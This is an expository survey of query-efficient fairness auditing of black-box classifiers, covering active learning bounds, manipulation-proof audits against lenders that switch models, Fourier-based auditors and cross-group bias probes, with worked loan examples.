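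For some populations, active learning saves no queries. Suppose the applicants have two features and are spaced evenly around a circle, and the lender refuses all of them. A straight line can separate any one applicant from everyone else, so knowing that the others were refused doesn't reveal the decision on that person. The auditor therefore needs about 1/α queries to reduce the error to α, as with random queries. The star number of a model class is the largest number of points it can single out in this way. *Efficient Active Auditing* notes that this number is unlimited for linear classifiers even with two features, so in the worst case an active learner restricted to real applicants has no advantage over a passive one.

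The logarithmic number of queries also depends on the lender's model belonging to the class. If the lender approves by income but also refuses applicant 9 for an unrelated reason, an auditor who assumes a cut-off will infer an approval and never query that person. Learners that tolerate such exceptions have to keep querying. The bound on their number of queries in *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* includes a term proportional to the number of people examined. This term is zero only if the best model in the class makes no errors.

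Yan and Zhang tested learning-based audits on logistic regression models trained on criminal-justice records (COMPAS) and student-performance data, with budgets of 20 to 120 queries. They compared CAL, random queries and their own algorithm for manipulation-proof audits. For each method, they drew 500 models from the final version space and averaged the errors in their gaps. Generally, at least one of the two active methods beat random queries, but neither was consistently better than the other. The random-query auditor also used the hypothesis class, so the experiment measures only the benefit of choosing queries, not of knowing the class.

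### Linear models and Gaussian groups

In one setting, Yan and Zhang found nearly the exact number of queries an audit needs. Each applicant x has d numerical features, which follow a Gaussian distribution within each group, and the auditor knows each group's mean and covariance. The lender approves x if a·x + b ≥ 0. The auditor doesn't know the weights a or the intercept b, which can take any values.

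For each group, the auditor first changes coordinates so that the group's average applicant is at the origin and the features are uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 1. The group's distribution is then the same in every direction, so its approval rate depends only on the distance r from the origin to the boundary and on which side of the boundary the origin lies. The rate is Φ(r) if the lender approves the average applicant and Φ(−r) if the lender refuses, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

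To find r, the auditor looks for the points where the boundary crosses the coordinate axes. If it crosses axis i at a distance mᵢ from the origin, then

1/r² = 1/m₁² + 1/m₂² + … + 1/m_d²

For example, if the only two features have crossings at 1.5 and 2, then 1/r² is 0.694 and r is 1.2. A lender that refuses this group's average applicant approves Φ(−1.2), or 11.5%, of the group. A third feature with a crossing at 1,000 would add only 0.000001 to the sum, so the auditor can ignore it.

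To estimate one group's approval rate to within ε, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Query the average applicant. The answer shows which side of the boundary the origin is on.
2. On each axis, query two invented applicants at a distance of √(2d·ln(1/ε)), one in each direction. If the two get the same decision on every axis, the boundary is so far away that the approval rate is within ε of 0 or 1, and the audit of this group ends.
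3. Otherwise, query two applicants on each axis at a much larger distance β. If both get the same decision, skip that axis, because its crossing is too distant to matter.
4. On each remaining axis, find the crossing by binary search. Query the midpoint of the interval, keep the half in which the decision changes, and repeat until the interval is shorter than ε.
5. Combine the crossings into r and convert r into an approval rate.

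Yan and Zhang prove that if every crossing is off by at most ε, the resulting r is also off by at most ε, so small errors on many axes don't add up. Skipping the distant axes adds at most another ε. The slope of Φ never exceeds 0.4, so an error of 2ε in r changes the approval rate by at most 0.8ε.

The paper's query count is 1 + 4d + d·log₂(β/ε), where β = 2·d^(5/2)·(ln(1/ε))^(3/4)/√ε. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, β is about 19,900 and the count is 250. A full audit can take slightly more queries per group, because each group's rate must be estimated to within ε/2 for the gap to be within ε, and because the binary search starts from an interval of length 2β. With both corrections, the maximum is 281 queries per group, or 562 in all.

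For the same tolerance, random sampling needs 19,208 people per group by the normal approximation and 87,641 by Hoeffding's inequality. Those figures allow a 5% chance of failure, whereas the axis search never fails if its assumptions hold. The table compares the number of queries each method needs per group in other cases, using the normal approximation for random sampling.

| Tolerance | Axis search, 10 features | Axis search, 100 features | Axis search, 1,000 features | Random sampling, any number of features |
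|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 241 | 3,301 | 41,001 | 769 |
| 0.01 | 281 | 3,601 | 45,001 | 19,208 |
| 0.001 | 331 | 4,201 | 50,001 | 1,920,800 |

The number of queries the axis search needs depends mainly on the number of features, d, while random sampling depends only on the tolerance, ε. At a tolerance of 0.05, random sampling already needs fewer queries than the axis search for a model with 28 features. At 0.01, it starts to need fewer at about 460 features. An auditor who uses whichever method needs fewer queries will make on the order of min(d, 1/ε²) queries, up to logarithmic factors.

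Yan and Zhang also prove that no auditor can improve on this order of growth. In their hard case, one group is Gaussian and everyone in the other group is identical. The lender's weights are random, with a variance slightly above or slightly below a fixed value. Larger weights bring the boundary closer to the average applicant and change the approval rate, so an accurate audit would reveal which variance the lender used. Each query in a new direction gives the auditor at most one new random number with that variance. Distinguishing two variances that differ by a fraction ε takes about 1/ε² such numbers, unless the auditor runs out of new directions first, which happens after d queries.

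The bound holds even if the auditor sees the exact score a·x + b instead of a yes or no. It also means that, in this setting, estimating the gap takes about as many queries as learning the whole boundary when d is well below 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors.

### Invented applicants and real ones

The axis search is hard to use on a real lender. With ten features and a tolerance of 0.01 for the gap, β is about 31,200 standard deviations. If incomes have a standard deviation of $30,000 and are uncorrelated with the other features, the auditor has to submit one application with an income above $900 million a year and another with an equally large negative income. The proof would also work with d^(5/4) in place of d^(5/2), but the incomes would still be around $50 million. A loan form might reject such entries, and a lender would notice them. The method also needs features that vary continuously,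 so it can't handle yes/no features such as whether the applicant owns a home.

An auditor could instead query only people drawn from the real population. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, studied the effect of this restriction on learning a linear classifier. For Gaussian populations, and many others, a learner restricted to real people needs only about d·log³d·log(d/(εδ)) queries, almost as few as one who can invent people. However, to find suitable people to query, Sharma's procedure has to look through a number of people that is exponential in d, even for a uniform distribution.

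Much of the advantage disappears with a pool of realistic size. Sharma cites a 2024 result by Diakonikolas and colleagues that a learner with a pool of m people from a Gaussian population needs at least about d/(ε·log m) queries if the boundary can lie anywhere. If a lender approves very few applicants, for example, it refuses almost everyone in the pool, and the auditor has to find someone it approves before tracing the boundary. An auditor who can invent applicants can instead move along an axis until the decision changes.

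### A lower bound for every kind of model

The Gaussian result covers only linear models. Yan and Zhang also prove a lower bound for any hypothesis class with VC dimension d of at least 1,600 and any tolerance ε of at most 1/40. If an auditor, adaptive or not, has a query budget below a certain constant times min(d, 1/ε²), then for some population and some model in the class, its estimate misses the true gap by more than ε with probability above 1/8.

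The proof makes the earlier coin-tossing argument precise. By the definition of VC dimension, the class can label some set of d inputs in every possible way. One of these inputs is all of group B, and the lender refuses it. Group A is spread evenly over the other d − 1. The lender decides each input in group A by tossing a coin slightly biased towards either approval or refusal, and the auditor has to work out the direction of the bias. Whatever the results of the tosses, the class contains a model that makes exactly those decisions.

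As before, each new query shows the auditor only one more toss, and the auditor needs on the order of 1/ε² tosses to identify the coin. The dimension matters because group A has only d − 1 distinct inputs, so if d is small, the auditor can query them all and compute the gap exactly.

When the VC dimension exceeds about 1/ε², adaptive querying therefore improves on random sampling by at most a constant factor in the worst case, because random sampling needs only about 1/ε² queries. That threshold is 1,600 for a tolerance of 0.025, the largest the theorem covers, and 10,000 for a tolerance of 0.01. A linear model with d features has a VC dimension of d + 1, so one with 2,000 features exceeds the first threshold but not the second.

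The theorem describes how the number of queries needed grows, but it is not useful for setting a query budget. The constant in the proof is 1/2,400, so for a tolerance of 0.01 and a VC dimension of 10,000 it rules out only audits of four queries or fewer. The worst case is also extreme, since all the applicants have inputs that the class can label arbitrarily. In a real population, even a very flexible model may give similar applicants similar decisions, and an adaptive auditor could then need fewer queries than the bound suggests. Below the threshold, the theorem guarantees only that the auditor needs on the order of d queries. Whether any method gets close to d depends on the population and on whether the auditor may invent applicants.

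### Why the auditor has to randomise

Random sampling matches the lower bound for flexible models because the lender cannot predict whom the auditor will query. Yan and Zhang use an example to show how much an auditor loses by following a fixed rule. The lender refuses everyone in group B and may approve or refuse each of the n members of group A independently. The gap is then the approval rate in group A, and the auditor wants to estimate it to within 1/4.

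Let n be one million, and suppose the auditor uses a deterministic method with fewer than 500,000 queries. If a lender refuses everyone, the method queries a certain list of people, and every answer is "no". Now consider a second lender that refuses the people on this list and approves everyone else in group A. The auditor's first query is the same and gets the same answer, so the second query is also the same, and so on to the end of the list. This holds even if the method uses earlier answers to choose each query. Both audits therefore end with the same estimate. But the first lender's gap is 0 and the second lender's is more than 1/2, so the estimate is off by more than 1/4 for at least one of them.

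An auditor who picks people at random from group A needs only 24 queries to estimate the group's approval rate to within 1/4 with 90% probability, by Hoeffding's inequality, however large the group is. A lender can still arrange its approvals to fall outside any particular set of 24 people, but only if it knows the set in advance. A regulator can therefore publish its sampling method, but should draw the applicants only after the lender has fixed its model.

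The axis search for linear models always gives a correct answer, even though it uses no randomness. A lender using a linear model cannot refuse a scattered list of people while approving everyone around them, so it cannot hide its approvals from the search.

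## Audit sets that still hold after the model is changed

A lender can replace its model as soon as an audit ends, leaving the auditor with an estimate for a model no longer in use. Yan and Zhang cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a precedent for companies gaming a test. Their manipulation-proof estimation is designed for cases where the lender switches models but keeps its answers on the audit set the same. The lender must keep them the same because the auditor can resubmit the audit set at any time and compare the answers.

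### The guarantee

Let H be the hypothesis class and H(h, S) the version space that remains after model h has answered the audit set S. An auditing method is manipulation-proof with tolerance ε if, for any lender's model h in H, it produces an audit set S and an estimate μ̂ such that

|μ(h′) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every model h′ in H(h, S)

The lender's current model is in the version space H(h, S), so the estimate is accurate now as well as after a switch. A suitable μ̂ exists exactly when the μ-diameter of the version space is at most 2ε. (Godinot and colleagues (2024) require a diameter below ε, half this limit.) The condition contains no failure probability, and an auditor who knows H and the population can work out whether it holds once the answers are in.

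The auditor can also report the interval from the lowest to the highest gap that a consistent model can have. The lender's true gap lies in this interval, and so does the gap of any consistent replacement, even if the budget runs out while the interval is still wider than 2ε. If the permitted gap is 0.1 and the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.08, the lender complies now and will still comply after any switch that preserves its answers to the audit queries.

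The guarantee no longer holds if the new model lies outside H or if different people start to apply. It also depends on truthful answers during the audit. The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues uses "manipulation-proof" for audits of providers that falsify their answers, which is a different problem. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), the owner tells the auditor about an update, and the auditor identifies which updates would preserve the audited property.

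An audit that identifies the lender's model exactly always satisfies the definition. *XAudit* (2022), which studies auditors who receive explanations along with the answers, notes that two of its methods are manipulation-proof for this reason. It is harder to keep the guarantee when the audit stops before the model is fully identified.

### The price of the guarantee

Yan and Zhang reuse the example from their argument for randomising to show how many more queries the guarantee can require. In this example, the lender refuses everyone in group B and decides on each of the n members of group A independently. With a tolerance of 1/4, 24 random queries were enough for a direct estimate.

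Suppose n is one million and the lender refuses everyone. The auditor receives 24 refusals and correctly reports a gap of 0. The lender then starts approving the other 999,976 members of group A. Its answers on the audit set don't change, but its gap is now above 0.9999.

To rule this out, the auditor has to query half the group. After q queries, the other n − q decisions could all be "yes" or all be "no", so the μ-diameter is (n − q)/n regardless of which people the auditor chose or what the answers were. The diameter falls to 2ε, which is 1/2 here, only when q reaches 500,000. With a tolerance of 0.05, the auditor needs 900,000 queries, compared with 738 for a direct estimate that is within that tolerance 95% of the time.

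The guarantee fails for large models because they come close to this extreme case. In a more rigid class, the number of queries needed depends on which gaps the models have and how quickly the answers rule them out.

### The audit as a game

Suppose the lender has not settled on a model and makes up each answer as it goes along, as long as some model in H fits all the answers so far. The auditor wants the audit to end quickly and the lender wants to prolong it. It ends when the μ-diameter is at most 2ε. Yan and Zhang define Cost(V) as the number of queries still to come if both sides play perfectly and V is the current version space:

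Cost(V) = 0 if the μ-diameter of V is at most 2ε

Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V[x, y]) otherwise

Here x is an applicant, y is an answer, and V[x, y] contains the models in V that give answer y for applicant x. The auditor picks x to make the remaining Cost small, and the lender picks y to make it large. Yan and Zhang adapted this definition from earlier work on learning a model exactly, where the game ends only when a single model remains.

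The optimal deterministic algorithm follows from the definition. At each step, the auditor queries the applicant for whom the worse of the two possible answers leaves the lowest Cost. When the diameter is at most 2ε, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint of the remaining gaps. This never takes more than Cost(H) queries.

No deterministic method can guarantee an accurate estimate with fewer queries. The lender can answer each query in whichever way leaves the higher Cost. Each query then lowers the Cost by at most 1, so the Cost is still above zero when the queries run out. Two models whose gaps differ by more than 2ε then both fit all the answers, and no single estimate can be within ε of both gaps.

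This argument also rules out direct estimation, so a deterministic auditor saves no queries in the worst case by giving up the stronger guarantee. A deterministic auditor reports the same estimate for any two models that agree on the audit set, so a deterministic method that is accurate for every model in the class is also manipulation-proof. The axis search for linear models is an example, provided its assumptions about the lender and the applicants hold.

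### A class of six models

Suppose four people apply for loans, P and Q from group A and R and S from group B. The lender uses one of six models.

| Model | P | Q | R | S | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.5 |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no | 0.5 |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | no | yes | 0 |
| 5 | no | no | yes | no | −0.5 |
| 6 | no | no | no | yes | −0.5 |

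With a tolerance of 0.1, the audit can end only when all the remaining models have the same gap. To find Cost(H), the auditor considers each possible first query and works out how many more queries would be needed after each answer.

| First query | Models left after "yes" | Cost | Models left after "no" | Cost | Total in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2 | 0 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 2 |
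| Q | 1, 3, 4 | 1 | 2, 5, 6 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 1, 3, 5 | 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 2 | 3 |
| S | 4, 6 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2 | 3 |

Querying R eliminates half the models whatever the answer, but all three gaps remain possible, and separating them takes two more queries. Querying P can leave four models, but these have only two different gaps, which querying Q separates. Cost(H) is therefore 2. Identifying the model itself would take three queries, because two yes/no answers can distinguish at most four models.

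Suppose the lender uses model 3. The auditor finds that it refuses P and approves Q, and reports a gap of 0. The lender could switch to model 4, which approves S instead of R, but the gap would still be 0. Another auditor samples one person from each group and draws Q and R. Model 3 approves both, so this auditor also correctly reports a gap of 0 after two queries. But model 1 also approves Q and R, and its gap is 0.5.

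### Comparison with random sampling and active learning

Yan and Zhang could not give a simple formula for Cost(H), so they bounded it using the two baseline methods. The first bound is

Cost(H) ≤ O(ln|H| / ε²)

where |H| is the number of models in the class. The stronger guarantee therefore adds at most a factor of ln|H| to the cost of direct estimation by random sampling.

The proof relies on a sample that represents every model in the class at once. With ε and δ both at 0.05, a union bound over a million models raises the earlier figure of 1,476 people per group to 7,002. With 95% probability, every model's gap on the sample is then within 0.05 of its true gap. All the models that fit the lender's answers have the same gap on the sample, so their true gaps are all within 0.05 of that value. A large enough random sample is thus manipulation-proof with high probability. At least one fixed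 sample must therefore work with certainty, and a deterministic auditor can query it.

This is consistent with the million-applicant example. That class contains 2ⁿ models, so ln|H| is about 0.69n and the bound exceeds the population size.

The bound can also be very loose for small models. There are infinitely many linear classifiers, but on a finite list of N applicants, a class with VC dimension d can produce at most (eN/d)^d different sets of decisions. For linear classifiers with ten features and 6,172 applicants, ln|H| is at most about 81, and the calculation gives a required sample of roughly 34,000 people per group, more than there are on the list.

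The second bound comes from CAL, the disagreement-based learner described earlier:

Cost(H) ≤ O(θ · ln|H| · ln(1/ε))

Here θ is the disagreement coefficient, and the bound treats the smaller group's share p as a constant. CAL can continue until every remaining model's gap is within ε of the lender's. Yan and Zhang make the method deterministic by replacing the random draw in each round with a fixed sample that has the same useful properties.

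The optimal algorithm can need far fewer queries than either bound. If all the models in a class have nearly the same gap, Cost(H) is zero, no matter how hard they are to tell apart.

### Why the best queries are hard to find

Cost(H) can be calculated by hand for six models, but the calculation quickly becomes infeasible for larger classes. Even approximating it is hard. Yan and Zhang prove that if an algorithm could approximate Cost(H) to within a factor of 0.3·ln|H| in time polynomial in |H|, the number of possible applicants and 1/ε, then every problem in NP could be solved in only slightly more than polynomial time, which complexity theorists generally consider impossible.

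The proof uses set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a given collection so that together they contain every element. Suppose one model refuses everyone, while each of the others approves at least one person and has a gap that differs from the first model's by more than 2ε. If every answer is a refusal, the auditor cannot stop until the answers have ruled out all the other models. Each refusal rules out exactly the models that would have approved that applicant. Finding the shortest sufficient list of applicants is therefore a set cover problem, which is known to be hard even to approximate.

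Godinot et al. (2024) observed that this also makes it hard to predict how much an auditor would gain over random sampling, because the theoretical guarantees are stated in terms of Cost(H).

### Guessing the model before querying it

Yan and Zhang's practical algorithm never computes Cost. The auditor guesses the lender's model, works out which answers would settle the gap if the guess were right, and only then queries the lender:

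1. A learning algorithm proposes a guess based on the answers so far. The list T of people to query starts empty.
2. Among the models in H that agree with the guess on everyone in T, the auditor finds the one with the highest gap and the one with the lowest.
3. If these two gaps differ by more than 2ε, the auditor adds people to T on whom at least one of the two models disagrees with the guess, then returns to step 2.
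4. Otherwise, the auditor queries the lender on everyone in T. If all the answers match the guess, the auditor reports the midpoint of the two gaps and stops. If any answer differs, the auditor returns to step 1 with the new answers.

Only step 4 uses queries. In the six-model example, suppose the guess is model 3 but the lender uses model 5. With T empty, the auditor finds model 1 with a gap of 0.5 and model 5 with a gap of −0.5. Model 1 disagrees with the guess about P, and model 5 disagrees with it about Q. If the auditor adds P and Q to T, only models 3 and 4 still agree with the guess on T. Both have a gap of 0, so the auditor queries the lender.

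The lender refuses P as expected but also refuses Q, so the guess was wrong. The learning algorithm then proposes model 5, which fits both answers. P and Q also determine the gap for this guess, and the auditor has already queried both, so the audit ends after two queries with an estimated gap of −0.5.

Step 2 is an ordinary training problem, except that the model must agree with the guess on everyone in T. The auditor labels everyone in group A "yes" and everyone in group B "no", and gives the two groups equal total weight. A model's weighted error on these labels is the share of A it refuses plus the share of B it approves, which equals 1 minus its gap. The model with the lowest error therefore has the highest gap, and reversing the labels gives the model with the lowest gap.

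Step 3 is another set cover problem. For every pair of models whose gaps differ by more than 2ε, T must include someone on whom at least one of the two models differs from the guess. There can be up to |H|² such pairs, too many to list, so the auditor handles them only as step 2 finds them, which makes this an online set cover problem. Everyone in the population starts with the same small weight and a random threshold. When a new pair appears, the auditor repeatedly doubles the weights of the people who would rule it out, until those weights add up to more than 1. Anyone whose weight has reached their threshold joins T. Weights grow fastest for people who can rule out many pairs.

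With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of queries is at most

O(Cost(H) · M · log(|H|M/δ) · log|X|)

where |X| is the number of possible applicants and M is the largest number of wrong guesses the learning algorithm can make. One suitable learner, the halving algorithm, predicts each decision by a majority vote of the models still possible. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so M is at most log₂|H|. For any one guess, the shortest sufficient list has at most Cost(H) people, because the lender in the game could answer exactly as the guess predicts. The other two factors come from the online set cover method. The failure probability δ applies only to the number of queries, since the estimate is within ε whenever the algorithm stops.

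With a million models, 10,000 possible applicants and δ = 0.05, these factors multiply Cost(H) by about 3,600, even if the hidden constant is 1. If Cost(H) is 3, the bound already exceeds the number of applicants. The bound shows that the number of queries grows slowly with the size of the class, but it doesn't help in setting a query budget. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* objects that active audits of this kind often amount to reconstructing the model, so their guarantees depend on how hard the model is to learn. The factor M is one example of this dependence.

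The guarantee also assumes that step 2 finds the true extremes. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is intractable in general, so auditors have to use approximate methods. If an approximate method misses the most extreme consistent model, the interval it gives is too narrow, and the audit may stop before the estimate is manipulation-proof. Running time is also an obstacle for large models, because the auditor has to train new models repeatedly.

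### Experiments on student and criminal-justice records

In the experiments on logistic regression models described earlier, Yan and Zhang also measured the μ-diameter after audits with their own algorithm, with CAL and with random sampling. The groups were Caucasian and non-Caucasian defendants in the COMPAS criminal-justice data, and female and male students in the Student Performance data. They ran each method 50 times at each budget of 20, 50, 80, 100 and 120 queries. In the versions of the datasets that Godinot and colleagues used in 2024, COMPAS has 6,172 records and Student Performance has 395, so 120 queries would cover about 2% of the first and 30% of the second.

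For each audit set, the researchers searched for the consistent models with the highest and lowest gaps. They penalised models for departing from the lender's answers and looked for the smallest penalty that made a model match all of them. They measured the μ-diameter as the difference between the two gaps.

Their algorithm produced the smallest diameter at every budget on both datasets. CAL generally did about as well as random sampling or better. The algorithm's lack of a consistent advantage over CAL in average error is plausible, because it chooses queries to bring the extreme models closer together, while the average depends on all the consistent models. A weakness of the ranking by diameter is that the algorithm chooses its queries using estimates of the same extremes that the researchers then measured. The audit and the evaluation could therefore both miss a consistent model that the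 search tends not to find.

Later experiments suggest that the choice of queries matters less when the model is simple and there are many records. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) searched for the most biased model that a company could switch to after an audit. For logistic regression on COMPAS, auditing more than about 50 people left the company very little room to increase the gap, even when the auditor chose them at random. Choosing people near the decision boundary helped only slightly. On Student Performance, choosing them this way consistently beat random selection, by a wider margin for neural networks than for logistic regression. However, this method relied on the company's own decision boundary, which a black-box auditor does not know.

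Godinot and colleagues found a similar difference in 2024, when they audited a random 10% of the records in each dataset. Linear models allowed little manipulation on COMPAS but more on Student Performance. Their explanation is that even a simple model can fit a large part of a small dataset. The query budgets also differed, at about 617 for COMPAS and 40 for Student Performance. An auditor of a linear model who can make several hundred random queries may therefore gain little from the more complicated algorithm.

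## Estimating group gaps without reconstructing the model

The active methods described so far estimate the gap by narrowing down which model the lender uses. For example, an auditor who runs the axis search on a linear model learns where its boundary crosses the axes. That is almost enough to reconstruct the model, though the audit only requires the gap.

Providers worry that outsiders will copy their models through the interface. According to *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), few such attacks provably reproduce the decision boundary, and those that do often need extra information, such as which leaf of a decision tree an input reached. But an approximate copy may be good enough for a competitor, or for an applicant who wants to know which answers score well. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) focuses mainly on applicants. A public agency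 that scores grant proposals with its own model has no trade secret to protect, but it must still hide the scoring logic from people who could exploit it.

An auditor who samples at random doesn't reconstruct the model, but does collect its decisions on individual people. A tolerance of 0.05 requires 1,476 people per group, and the resulting 2,952 labelled examples are plenty for training a copy of a linear model with ten features.

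### Reading the gap from Fourier coefficients

Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, proposed a method that needs no hypothesis class and aims to learn only the parts of the model that matter for the audit. The basic version applies to models with yes/no features. The auditor codes each feature and decision as +1 or −1. A parity function multiplies together a subset of the features, and any model with n such features can be written as a weighted sum of the 2ⁿ possible parity functions. The weights are called the model's Fourier coefficients.

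Suppose a lender uses three features: x₁ is +1 for group A and −1 for group B, x₂ is +1 for a high income, and x₃ is +1 for a homeowner. All eight combinations are equally common, and the lender approves anyone with at least two +1s. Then

h(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

The lender approves three quarters of group A and one quarter of group B, so the gap is 0.5, which is also the coefficient of x₁. This is no accident. The coefficient of x₁ is the average of h(x)·x₁. With approval rates r_A and r_B, the average decision in each group is 2r − 1 in this coding, so

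average of h(x)·x₁ = ½(2r_A − 1) − ½(2r_B − 1) = r_A − r_B

The same coefficients give the model's robustness, which Ajarra and colleagues define as the probability that a decision changes when the input is randomly perturbed. If each feature flips with probability 10%, the auditor squares each coefficient, multiplies it by 0.8 once for each feature in its parity, and adds up the results. Here the sum is 3 × ¼ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.8³ = 0.728, so the decision changes with probability (1 − 0.728)/2, or 13.6%. The same calculation measures individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get similar decisions, with the perturbation defining who counts as similar.

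A single set of coefficients can therefore reveal problems that don't show up in the gap. For example, h(x) = −x₁x₂ describes a lender that approves only low-income members of A and high-income members of B. The gap is zero, but changing any applicant's group would reverse the decision.

With 30 features there are about a billion coefficients, so the auditor looks only for the large ones, using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm from cryptography. It splits the parities into those that include x₁ and those that don't, then estimates the sum of squared coefficients in each half by querying people who share some features and differ in others. It drops any half with a small total and splits the rest on the next feature. The squared coefficients add up to 1, so at most 100 coefficients can be 0.1 or larger, which keeps the search manageable.

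For the demographic parity gap, this method needs about the same order of queries as random sampling. Ajarra and colleagues prove an upper bound of about (1/ε²)·log(1/δ), ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the random sampling rate. This makes sense because the coefficient of x₁ is itself an average over random applicants. Their lower bound, of order δ/ε², shrinks as the auditor demands more confidence (smaller δ), so it is loose for any strict audit.

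For robustness and individual fairness, they give a faster rate of about (1/ε)·√log(1/δ). This rate cannot hold for every model, because it needs more structure than a model that decides at random has. Suppose a lender settled each decision with a coin that came up "yes" either 25% or 30% of the time. Two different people would get different decisions in 37.5% of cases with the first coin and 42% with the second, and telling the coins apart takes on the order of 1/ε² queries.

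In experiments on several datasets, the method estimated robustness and individual fairness with lower error than the baselines at every perturbation level tested. It also estimated group gaps more accurately and faster than existing auditors.

Ajarra and colleagues also call their estimate manipulation-proof, but they mean something different from Yan and Zhang. They prove that it still holds after changes to half of the coefficients (2ⁿ⁻¹). In the example, the lender could stop considering home ownership and approve anyone who is in group A or has a high income. Four of the other coefficients change, but the coefficient of x₁ and the gap stay at 0.5. However, a lender is free to change that coefficient too, whereas Yan and Zhang's guarantee relies on answers that the auditor can recheck.

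The method doesn't solve the confidentiality problem either. The auditor still sees individual decisions, and when a model is simple, its large coefficients describe it completely, as the four coefficients in the example do for the lender's model.

### Queries that return only differences

In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu have the auditor use cross-group queries, each of which contains one person from each group and returns only the differences between the model's decisions on them. With two groups, A and B, the answer is 1 if the model approves only the person from A, −1 if it approves only the person from B, and 0 if it approves both or neither. The model's bias probe is the function that gives this answer for every possible pair.

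The average difference equals the gap, however the auditor pairs people up. Let X_A be a random member of group A and X_B a random member of group B. Then

E[h(X_A) − h(X_B)] = E[h(X_A)] − E[h(X_B)] = μ(h)

The first step holds even if the choice of X_B depends on X_A, because the expectation of a difference is always the difference of the expectations. Each person, taken alone, only needs to be a fair draw from their group. With more than two groups, the argument applies to every pair, and the largest gap is the largest absolute value among the average differences.

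The ten loan applicants from the first example show this. The lender approves applicants 7 to 10, and the table pairs the members of A with those of B in two ways.

| Pairs (A with B) | Differences | Average | Individual decisions revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–1, 6–2, 7–4, 9–5, 10–8 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 3–8, 6–1, 7–2, 9–4, 10–5 | −1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 8 |

Although the average is the same, the pairing affects how many queries the audit needs and how much it reveals. The first row matches people by income rank within each group, and its differences have a variance of 0.24. The variance is 0.64 in the second row, so an auditor who averages randomly drawn pairs from that row needs about 2.7 times as many pairs for the same accuracy. Independent pairing gives a variance of 0.40. Matching similar people is better for both auditor and lender, at least when income drives the decisions.

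### How much the differences give away

An answer of 1 or −1 reveals the lender's decisions on both people, while 0 shows only that the lender approved both or refused both. If the auditor may also pair people freely, then after one answer of 1 or −1, further queries can reveal every other decision. Suppose the pair 9–5 returns 1, so the lender approves applicant 9 and refuses applicant 5. The auditor can now pair applicant 5 with any other member of A, and the answer will be the decision on that person. Pairing applicant 9 with the other members of B reveals the decisions on them.

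Ajarra and Basu require the auditor to choose the pairing rule before the audit and keep to it, so that the pairs are a random sample. A fixed rule also blocks this attack, as long as it doesn't pair the same person with many others.

Adding groups weakens the protection. With k groups there are 2ᵏ possible patterns of decisions, and the differences reveal the exact pattern unless everyone was approved or everyone was refused. Those two exceptions are half of the four possible patterns with two groups, but only two of 1,024 with ten groups.

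Ajarra and Basu argue that recovering the model from these answers is hard in principle. They prove that finding the smallest set of cross-group queries that would identify any model on a list is NP-complete. This is weak protection, because someone copying a model doesn't need the smallest set. The proof also works for ordinary queries. In the proof, one person in each pair gets the same known decision under every model, so the difference between their decisions carries exactly the same information as the other person's decision.

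### How ALeBi chooses its queries

The auditing algorithm, ALeBi, is CAL applied to pairs instead of individuals. It draws pairs at random according to the fixed rule, queries only those on which the remaining probes differ, and discards every probe inconsistent with an answer. At the end, it picks any remaining probe and computes the gap from it without further queries.

Suppose the ten applicants' lender has declared that it uses an income cut-off, and the auditor draws from the first row of pairs.

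| Pair drawn | Answer | Cut-offs still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 9–5 | 1 | 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 6, 7 |
| 6–2 | 0 | 7 |
| 10–8 | skipped | 7 |
| 3–1 | skipped | 7 |

Three queries give the correct gap of 0.4, but they also reveal the lender's exact cut-off, even though the auditor never asked about an individual. When the class of models is rigid, learning the probe can reveal the whole model. Ajarra and Basu measure this exposure in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of models possible before the audit divided by the number possible after it. A reduction from 1,000 models to 20 leaks 5.64 bits. Here the count falls from eleven to one, so the audit leaks all 3.46 bits.

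### The inter-group star number

The number of queries depends on how many pairs the auditor has to check one by one. The inter-group star number s is the size of the largest set of pairs for which some reference probe has a rival probe for each pair, where the rival differs from the reference on that pair and agrees with it on the rest of the set. If the lender's model has the reference probe, the auditor can rule out each rival only by querying the pair on which it differs. The inter-group star number is the star number from ordinary active learning, applied to pairs of people.

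The bounds also involve D, the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension, which plays the role of the VC dimension for functions with more than two possible outputs. Let η be the share of pairs on which the learned probe may be wrong. For a small fixed δ, any auditor needs at least on the order of

max(D, min(s, 1/(2η)))

queries in the worst case. ALeBi examines n = (D + ln(4/δ))/η pairs and, up to constant factors, queries at most

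min(n, 1.72·s·ln(en/s) + ln(2/δ) + 1)

of them when s is at most n.

The logarithm comes from adding up the chances that each pair needs a query. Among the first r pairs in a random order, at most s have answers that the others don't determine, so the r-th pair needs a query with probability at most s/r. With s = 3, the hundredth pair needs a query at most 3% of the time. Over n pairs, these chances add up to at most about s·ln(en/s) expected queries.

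Ajarra and Basu present the star number as an answer to Yan and Zhang's open question about what determines the number of queries an audit needs. The star number determines how many queries it takes to learn the probe, which is a slightly different problem from estimating the gap, since two probes can differ on many pairs and still have the same gap. For the gap, Ajarra and Basu prove a separate lower bound of order min(s′, 1/ε), where s′ counts only alternatives to a probe that shows no difference on any of the pairs. This bound is far below the 1/ε² queries that very flexible models require.

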